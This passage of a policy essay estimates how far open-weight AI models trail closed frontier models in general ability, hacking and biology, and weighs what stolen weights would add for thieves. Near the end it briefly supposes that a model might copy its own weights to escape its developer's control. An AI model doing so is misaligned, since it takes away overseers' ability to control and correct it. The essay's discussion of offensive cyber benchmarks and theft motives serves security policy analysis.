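These lags are not directly comparable with Raschka's because the analysts count every threshold that a new open-weight model crosses, including low ones that closed models crossed long before. Kimi K2.5, for instance, accounts for one ten-month lag, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier overall. The difference between the public and private tests is more informative than either number alone, since the analysts treated both in the same way. Leaks may explain some of that difference, though. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and has access to most of its problems. The organisers of ARC-AGI have to send their puzzles to a closed developer's servers to test its models. Either kind of access could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag on private tests look too long.

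Closed models also seem better at ordinary work than open-weight models with similar scores. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls closed models "more robust and generally useful" and says Chinese developers focus slightly more on test scores because investors and users want to see them keeping up. Cloutier and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5, but they and their coworkers still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's software around the model, such as its coding tool Claude Code. A thief who took only the weights would not get that part of the advantage.

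Mozilla reports a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was about level with the best closed models at working in a command line and ahead of them at building web pages. On a test of professional knowledge work, however, Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, meaning graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. Open models also trailed at finding several facts in a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Developers ran most of these comparisons themselves, so the results are rough, but an estimate of the lag based on coding tests would miss differences like these.

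Poor testing can push the estimates the other way. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often avoid Chinese developers' servers and run open-weight models through other hosting companies. *How far behind are open models?* warns that bugs in those companies' set-ups can worsen a model's performance in ways that are hard to detect. That would exaggerate the lag, especially on private tests. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. They sometimes test new open-weight models late, too. In October 2025 Epoch AI thought its latest score gap was probably too large because it did not yet have enough results for models such as gpt-oss-120b.

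The test set-up can noticeably change even a closed model's score. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, while its official result was about 69%. A difference of a few points could change the estimated lag by weeks or months.

Nobody has measured these errors well enough to add them up. But results on public and private tests differ widely, and evidence from real work also suggests a longer lag. The true lag behind the public frontier is probably closer to six months than to three.

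### The lag behind models a thief could steal

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that people can already pay to use, but a thief could also take unreleased ones. Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge that developers may have had better models in private, which would make the lag longer.

Even in normal times, a model's weights exist for months before customers can use it. Cloutier and colleagues write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release. If the assumed training date is right, Ergo's lag counted from the end of training is 289 days, or between nine and ten months instead of about six.

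The gap seems to have grown by late 2026. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. These accounts are anonymous and include no test scores, so they can't be used to estimate the gap in months. But some of what the models have done is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

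A week later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Delaying training gives open-weight developers time to catch up with Anthropic's internal models as well as its public ones. Pausing releases holds back only the public models, so open-weight models may appear to be catching up while Anthropic's internal models are as far ahead as before.

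If an open-weight model matched Fable 5.2's score in March 2027, and no closed developer had released anything better by then, the score gap would be zero. Epoch's method would also give a lag of zero, because the best public closed model would no longer be significantly better. Raschka's method would give about four months, the time since Fable 5.2 came out. None of these measures would account for Anthropic's unreleased models.

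It is therefore well supported that open-weight models are only months behind public closed models, but much less certain that they are that close to the models a thief would most want. According to Mills, some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, open-weight models could catch up with the public closed models while falling further behind the internal ones, whose weights would be the most valuable to steal.

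## Whether the lag is longer for dangerous capabilities

Most of these estimates cover general ability, such as coding, mathematics and office work. A thief who wanted to do harm would care more about other skills, chiefly breaking into computer systems and helping to make biological weapons. If open-weight models were years behind in those skills, stolen weights would be far more useful to such a thief than the general lag suggests.

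A late 2025 assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by the American testing centre CAISI gave some sign of a longer lag for dangerous capabilities. The model came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5% on one set of hacking exercises and 50.5% to 65.6% on another. The contrast is partly due to MMLU-Pro having become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Even DeepSeek-R1 was only about two points behind GPT-5 on it. Testers have since measured hacking ability much more carefully, but they have done far less on biology.

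### Tests of hacking in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI gave GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight require at least ten years in the profession. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

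AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was released.

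AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate describes GLM-5.2, since V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the range. Using the better model is right for judging theft, because anyone can download it. AISI thought it had probably underestimated both models slightly, as it had not tuned its set-up for them. It also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models had just made with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April.

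CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the same month, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI combined several tests into one scale, much as Epoch does. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, but similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the published weights and tested the newest closed models with their outside filters switched off, which is roughly the state in which a thief would have both.

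The security company Irregular reached a similar overall verdict in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), placing the model in the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Irregular found GLM-5.2 less reliable. It matched those three on short technical tasks but solved none of the long scenarios in which each stage depends on the one before. It often completed the early stages and then failed to build on them.

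A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 made open-weight models look much weaker. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot launched the model on 16 July. They used ExploitBench, which is based on 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The model is told what each flaw is and earns credit for each milestone towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

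Kimi K3 was also well behind on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it in the institutes' earlier tests, and the two most reliable did so six and seven times. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which averaged step 11 and scored 24% on ExploitBench.

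The Decoder offers a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American officials had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and a model trained mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming might learn little about hacking. If that were the whole explanation, models from any developer that relied on distillation would stay weak at hacking. Releases over the next few months made this look less likely.

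### From August to December

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in Z.ai's own tests, the model had the highest score on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds and confirms known flaws. It scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's score but well short of Mythos 5's 78.0%.

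In October, Epoch AI compared models on a version of its index that uses only cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model was about level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed it between GPT-5.4 (March, 157 points) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162 points). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

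AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) appeared on 8 December and describes three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was about four and a half months behind when Moonshot began selling access to it and nearly five months behind when it published the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The April jump had reached open-weight models about as quickly as earlier progress had.

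*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for each range. The easiest, Doing Life, is a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network without a password. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in one of ten attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21, but their average performance was similar. The hardest range, Zero Energy, has no weakness that its builders know of. Both models failed all twelve of their attempts, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

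With only three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro's true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so it could be considerably better or worse than Mythos 5. Its failures on Zero Energy are also inconclusive, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail twelve times in a row about 28% of the time. AISI also compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with only one closed model. If a closed model older than Mythos 5 would have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on these ranges, the lag is longer than it looks.

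None of the ranges had people defending the network or any penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what a model could do to a well-run company. This should be true of open-weight and closed models alike. Open-weight models have also succeeded against real software. In an offline experiment described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on recent versions of a widely used browser without human help, although Epoch's researchers could not repeat this with another browser.

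### Why the results differ

Kimi K3's scores look much worse than a lag of a few months would suggest, mainly because the joint assessment compared it with the best closed models of the time. AISI's July study instead matched GLM-5.2 to the older closed model it resembled. When closed models improve suddenly, an open-weight model can be a few months behind and still score less than half as high. ExploitBench results from several testers show how quickly capabilities were advancing.

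| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | June | 78.0% | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | 32.2% | Shen |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 54.4% | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |

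Testers may have set the models up differently, so differences of a few points mean little. (CAISI's own earlier figure for GLM-5.2 was 21.4%.) Kimi K3 scored lower than both April models, which puts it more than three months behind on this test. A month later GLM-5.3 passed GPT-5.5 and came within three points of Mythos Preview, so it was about four months behind. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level "by all measures". He was close, though he may have been slightly generous, given Epoch's five-point difference between the two models.

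The length of the task also matters, because small differences in reliability compound. If one model completes each step of an attack 98% of the time and a weaker one 94% of the time, they would look almost equal on single-step tasks. Over 32 steps in a row, the better model would succeed $0.98^{32} \approx 52\%$ of the time and the weaker one $0.94^{32} \approx 14\%$. In real attacks, some steps are much harder than others and a model can often try again. Still, this pattern is consistent with what AISI and Irregular both found, which is that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long ones. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing during a long task.

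An average score can hide failure on the hardest items. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench from partial credit alone and never achieved the outcome an attacker would want most. A test that is too easy also hides differences between models. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym but was 24 points behind it on ExploitBench. According to Epoch AI, the closed models GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also looked alike on several tests because both scored close to the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks.

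Finally, Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is longer than some of the others partly because of when Epoch made it. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model, which would have been at the end of August, between four and five months after GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. By late October, the weights were about two months old and no open-weight model had replaced GLM-5.3 at the top of the index, so the lag had grown, as it does between any two releases.

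The best open-weight models seem to be about four to seven months behind public closed ones at hacking. This is not clearly longer than the general lag, which was also about six months by Epoch's best estimates. The second premise of the argument against costly security therefore holds up fairly well for hacking, except for the most capable closed models. In December, a thief with GPT-6 Astra's weights would have had a model that could break into a well-secured network in AISI's tests, which the best open-weight model had failed to do in twelve attempts. A five-month lag is more serious when it includes an advance like that.

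### Biology

The evidence on biology is much weaker. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. But CAISI says this test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model could do well on it by giving long, confident, wrong answers. The result is about safeguards, which matter little in a comparison of free and stolen weights, because whoever has the weights can train the refusals away in either case.

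CAISI's general science tests are a poor substitute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8 and about four points less than GPT-5.5. These scores are all so close to the maximum that they provide little information about the lag. On FrontierScience, which has olympiad problems in the same three subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the three closed models scored between 79% and 83%, with a standard error of about three points on each score. Answering exam questions is also very different from being able to help somebody make a pathogen.

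SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on biology more directly in August 2026. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that test on it. Refusals make the lag harder to measure because a closed model that declines to answer scores below its actual ability, which makes the open-weight model look closer than it is. CAISI and AISI avoided this problem in their hacking tests by running closed models with the filters off.

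SaferAI's finding is the only one of these that bears directly on the lag in dangerous biology, and it concerns a single model that Z.ai has since replaced. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. There are also reasons to expect the lag in biology to differ. Hacking ability comes largely with programming skill, which every developer is trying to improve. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens has fewer paying customers, and developers can more easily leave it out of the training data, although experiments with doing so have had mixed results. The lag could therefore be longer in biology than in hacking if developers of open-weight models chose to filter their training data. Whether it is longer remains an open question, and the second premise is unproven for biological weapons.

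### Developers that filter or delay

Developers could lengthen the lag in hacking by deliberately weakening their open releases, and Moonshot has tried this. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning problems. It then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

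Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering on its own unpublished test, which asked the model to attack recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released version solved 81.0%, failing twice as often, but it is still very capable and much better at this than Kimi K3 was. It is also the version that matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Moonshot has not shared the unfiltered version, so outsiders can't tell whether the filtering set the model back by a few weeks, several months, or too little to matter in practice.

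This kind of filtering could have only a limited effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, and filtering the data for that training would not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable data could also fine-tune the model to restore some of what Moonshot left out. The small effect Moonshot measured is consistent with Casper and colleagues' doubts about filtering out hacking knowledge.

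Moonshot's aim was also modest: to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It justified the release by saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A developer that follows this rule can publish a more dangerous model each time the closed frontier advances. The rule would stop open-weight models from overtaking closed ones, and perhaps keep them three months behind, but they are already further behind than that, so it would not widen the lag unless Moonshot chose a longer period.

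Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It presented the release as a benefit to defenders, arguing that an open world needs an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

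The two-week delay gave Z.ai's partners some time to fix flaws, but it was only 7% to 12% of a lag of four to seven months and can hardly have changed what a thief would gain from a closed model. Z.ai's training tended to shorten the lag. The company rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended. If training can unintentionally double a model's hacking ability, developers may not know how dangerous the model is until training ends. This is a reason to test before release, as both companies did, but testing only helps if the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

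The lag depends on whichever open-weight model is best at hacking, so a single developer cannot lengthen it by holding back. When Moonshot filtered its training data in the autumn, Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. A thief who wanted free help with an attack could use that model instead of Moonshot's Kimi. Every developer near the frontier would have to hold back, including those that use hacking test scores as a selling point. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.3's CyberGym score and hopes to attract security companies as customers.

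### Government limits on open releases

Governments could impose restraint on all developers at once. China's matters most because Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models. In October 2026 it proposed to ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. If officials treated a general model with strong hacking skills as one of these tools, they could delay the release of the next Kimi or GLM.

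The draft does not seem to go that far. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that it would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The draft was still open for public comment, so the final rules could be stricter or looser. China has reasons to keep them loose, since open release has made its models popular abroad and Xi Jinping has publicly supported it. Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, observes that Chinese AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

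In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. The White House already had a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of some closed frontier models before release, but it reportedly did not cover open ones. American AI companies had begun to raise the issue. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may be right, but OpenAI competes with those models, which is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

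American rules would affect the lag less than Chinese rules would. The best American open-weight models are further behind than the best Chinese ones, so restricting American releases would leave the strongest open-weight models available. The US government could forbid American companies to host or use Chinese models, but this would inconvenience law-abiding users and do little to stop a criminal or a foreign intelligence agency from downloading a copy elsewhere.

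Rules that actually stopped new open-weight releases in both countries would make stolen closed weights more valuable. Models already public would remain available, but they would improve only through fine-tuning, so the lag would grow for as long as closed models kept improving. A government that restricted open-weight models because of their hacking ability would therefore have a stronger reason to insist that closed developers protect their weights.

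## What stolen weights add to freely available ones

A thief's gain from stolen weights depends on his aims as well as on how many months free models lag behind closed ones. A free model five months behind the best closed one could do everything one thief wants and be useless to another. So the third premise of the argument against costly security, that free weights serve a thief nearly as well as stolen ones, may hold for some thieves but not others.

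There is hardly any direct evidence of what stolen weights add. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's cases involving Meta and Mistral were leaks. Any estimate of what a theft is worth therefore depends on reasoning about what thieves want, supplemented by data on what legitimate customers pay for the best models.

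### A formula and an invented example

A simple formula for the marginal value of theft, the thief's gain over free models and other substitutes, is

$$M = \int_{s}^{L} \bigl(V - F(t)\bigr)\,dt \;-\; K \;-\; U$$

$M$ is the marginal value, and $t$ is the number of months since the theft. $V$ is what the stolen model is worth to the thief each month, and $F(t)$ is what the best open-weight model would be worth to him in month $t$. The thief finishes setting up the stolen model at time $s$, and an open-weight model catches up with it at time $L$. The integral adds up the monthly difference in value between the two models from $s$ to $L$. $K$ is the cost of the theft, and $U$ is the extra cost of using the stolen model instead of the open-weight one. If an open-weight model catches up before the thief has finished setting up, he gains nothing and still bears the costs.

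$L$ is a forward-looking lag, unlike the lag in most published estimates. A newer closed model does not end this period, because the stolen model keeps its capabilities. $U$ counts only the difference in running costs, because open-weight models also cost money to run. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that anyone who runs one has to pay for computing power, engineering, maintenance and checking the output.

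In a hypothetical example, a stolen model is worth 100 a month to a thief, in arbitrary units. The best open-weight model is worth 70 a month at the time of the theft, and its value rises steadily to 100 over the next six months. The thief needs one month to set up the stolen model, and by then the open-weight model is worth 75. His advantage is therefore 25 a month at first and shrinks steadily to zero over the next five months. It averages 12.5 a month, so the theft gains him 5 × 12.5 = 62.5 before costs.

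Suppose instead that the thief has a task that only a model above a certain level can do. The stolen model is above that level, and free models reach it in month 6. Until then a free model is worth nothing to him, so he gains the full 100 a month for five months, or 500. The lag is six months in both cases, but the theft is worth eight times as much in this one.

Changing the timing gives these results, again before costs:

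| Invented case | Value rises smoothly | Value appears at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up takes 1 month, free models catch up in month 6 | 62.5 | 500 |
| Set-up takes 4 months, free models catch up in month 6 | 10 | 200 |
| Set-up takes 1 month, free models catch up in month 9 | 160 | 800 |

In the last row the free model starts at 55 instead of 70, because it is further behind and improves at the same speed. Delays hurt the thief more if value rises smoothly, because his advantage is greatest at the beginning. Three more months of set-up remove 84% of the value in the smooth version and 60% in the threshold version.

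The difference also affects how much security a developer needs. If the theft and the extra running costs come to 100, a thief in the first row would lose 37.5 in the smooth version and gain 400 in the threshold version. Fairly modest security could deter the thief in the smooth version, but in the threshold version the developer would have to raise the thief's costs above 500. This assumes that the thief knows the costs and benefits and weighs them against each other. $M$ measures only the thief's gain, and a theft that is worth little to the thief could still do other people a lot of harm.

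Anyone can pay to use a released closed model, so someone who wants help with ordinary programming has little reason to steal its weights. Stealing a released model is mainly useful for tasks that the developer would block or that the thief wants to hide from the developer. $F(t)$ should therefore be the value of the best substitute of any kind, including free weights and paid access under a false identity.

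*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a similar idea to study when developers should publish models. In its mathematical model, an attacker obtains an adequate substitute at a random time, at an average rate $\lambda$. If the original model would give the attacker a capability worth $q$, publishing it adds an expected $q e^{-\lambda t}$ at time $t$, because $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance that the attacker would still lack a substitute. The rates for independent routes add up. If an attacker would wait an average of six months for a suitable open-weight model and twelve months for a substitute made by distillation, the average wait for whichever came first would be four months. An estimate based on open-weight releases alone would therefore exaggerate what theft adds.

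Commey also separates when an attacker gets the weights from when he can use them, as $s$ does here. But Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or not, as in the threshold version of the example. That overstates the gain to a thief who could do most of what he wanted with a free model.

### Whether value rises smoothly or in jumps

Paying customers seem to put a high value on small differences in quality. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. On release, open models performed about 90% as well as closed ones on average, and they usually caught up within 13 weeks. They cost 23 cents per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Even so, closed models accounted for almost 80% of use and 96% of revenue between May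 and September 2025.

Newer data show more use of open-weight models but a similar preference for closed ones among people willing to pay. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that on a similar service, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens in July 2026 but less than 9% of spending. Customers were therefore paying about six times as much per token for closed models. In June, Anthropic alone accounted for 61% of spending and 32% of tokens, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Mozilla put the performance gap between open and closed models at only 3% in July but found that open models earned just 4% of the revenue.

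Many people pay six or eight times as much for a model that scores only slightly higher on tests, which suggests that a model's value isn't proportional to its scores. But a thief would gain less than these prices imply. Some customers stay with closed models because switching is expensive, and Nagle thinks others wrongly believe that open models perform badly or expose private data. Customers also pay for reliable service and for the tools around the model, neither of which comes with the weights.

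Stolen weights can also be worthless to a thief if a free model is already good enough for the task. Lambert argues in Interconnects that people who depend on coding agents will always pay for the best one, while many companies will settle for an open model that does a particular task well enough. A thief could be like either kind of customer. Somebody who wants to write convincing fraudulent emails can probably do so with a free model, and a better one would add little, however much better it is at other tasks.

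In hacking, the advantage of a stolen model depends heavily on whether the attacker can try again. Suppose a stolen model finds a usable flaw in half its attempts and a free model in a tenth. The free model needs ten attempts on average instead of two, so an attacker searching a copy of some software on his own computers can make up the difference by running it five times as much. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* recommends comparing the total cost of reaching a fixed standard, including the cost of checking wrong answers, which a cheaper model may produce more of. On this view, a better model mainly saves money, so its value rises smoothly as it improves.

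Repeated attempts help less against a guarded network, where a failure may alert the defenders. They don't help at all if the free model has practically no chance of success, as may be true of Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's hardest range. Even there, the free model may be useful for part of the job. Commey points out that a model can be an adequate substitute when the task is finding software flaws but not when it is carrying out a whole intrusion.

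So the same pair of models can fit both versions of the example, depending on the task. The third premise seems sound for tasks that open-weight models already do well and for tasks that an attacker can safely repeat. It is weakest just after closed models gain an ability that open-weight models lack altogether.

### Why somebody might steal weights

Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives a short list of possible motives, some of which he doubts make sense. He says he wrote it quickly, and it contains no data, but it covers a wide range of thieves. Free weights already satisfy some of these motives and don't help with others.

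Selling access to a stolen model looks like a poor business. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia does not have enough chips to match OpenAI's prices. A thief might do better with an unreleased model that was unusually good for its price, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release its best model and win back the customers. The developer could also identify a stolen model offered publicly, for instance by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the suspicious service.

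Free weights make selling access to a stolen model even less attractive. Any hosting company can offer an open-weight model legally, so the thief can charge extra only for the difference in quality. Criminal customers might not mind buying from a thief, but those who mainly want a model that never refuses can already get one elsewhere. A rival developer could do better by using stolen weights to build its own product. Covino and Delaney worry that Chinese companies could distil stolen American models and offer similar capabilities at much lower prices. Such a company would already have customers and computing power, and its product might be harder to recognise as a copy.

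A thief could instead sell the weights themselves to a government. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts they are worth that much, partly because open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A sensible buyer would pay no more than the value the weights add to what it can already do. Negotiations would also use up some of the lead. In the invented example, if finding a buyer added three months to the one-month set-up, the sale would be worth at most 10 with smoothly rising value, or at most 200 with value that appears at a threshold. The seller could offer copies to several states, but each would have reason to pay less if its rivals had the same model.

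Governments worry most about thieves who would misuse a model for attacks, surveillance or weapons development. Such a thief would want a model that doesn't refuse requests, and he can remove refusals from an open-weight model just as he can from a stolen one. Theft therefore helps him only if the stolen model is more capable, and how much it helps depends on the task.

Stolen models might also be more useful for misuse than open-weight models of equal general ability, because they might know more about dangerous subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen models could pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". Developers that expect to publish their weights have some reason to keep dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, while those that expect to keep their weights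 private can rely more on filters outside the model, which would not come with a stolen copy. Nobody seems to have measured how common this difference in knowledge is, and Moonshot's filtering had only a small effect on the model's hacking ability.

Free weights are a much worse substitute for an unreleased model than for a released one. The thief cannot rent an unreleased model either, so his alternatives are the public models, whether open-weight or rented. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing such a model if it would greatly speed up the thief's own AI research, and less if it would not. The invented example suggests that early theft is worth more because the thief's advantage starts larger and lasts longer. If he takes the same model three months earlier, free models need nine months to catch up instead of six, and the theft adds 160 instead of 62.5 in the smooth version.

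Some people might steal a model to publish it because they believe AI should be open to everyone. Other open-weight models don't meet their aim of releasing a particular closed model, though such people might feel less need to act if good models were already freely available. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to steal and publish a model because admitting the theft would harm their diplomatic relations. He also thinks it very unlikely that activists could break into a leading AI company, unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending.

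The formula works badly for this motive because the benefits and the harm go mostly to other people. Once a thief posts the weights online, they become the free alternative for everyone. Nobody else has a reason to steal that model, but anyone can misuse it, and until ordinary open-weight releases catch up, some people may be able to do things they could not do before. A theft for publication could therefore do more harm than a theft by a spy agency that keeps its copy secret, even if the activist gains nothing.

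Banerjee also mentions that a model might copy its own weights to another computer to escape its developer's control. In that case, no thief is choosing between a free model and a stolen one, so the availability of open weights is no reason to relax security.

The remaining motive is to learn how a rival builds its models. Banerjee thinks weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". Free weights may even be better for learning how to train a good model in general, since developers such as DeepSeek publish detailed descriptions of their methods with them. But free weights and these descriptions do not reveal what a particular closed developer does differently, which is what a competitor would most want to know.

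### What the file reveals and what it takes to run it

One person in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a web forum discussion, explains that a weights file would at least list the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its layers) and their sizes, and would probably name them too. These clues would help a thief reconstruct the architecture.

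Stolen weights don't include some parts of the model's design. Between layers, for example, a model applies an activation function, a simple mathematical rule that changes the values passing through. If the developer used a standard function throughout, a thief could try the known ones and see which made the model perform best. But a frontier model has too many tensors for a thief to try every possible arrangement of them.

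Another participant guesses that getting an unfamiliar model to run from named tensors alone could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the design was new. The participant cites Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which took a fair amount of effort to get working properly even though people had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the code. The upper end of that range is hard to take literally, but the Gemma example suggests that small mistakes in the code can matter.

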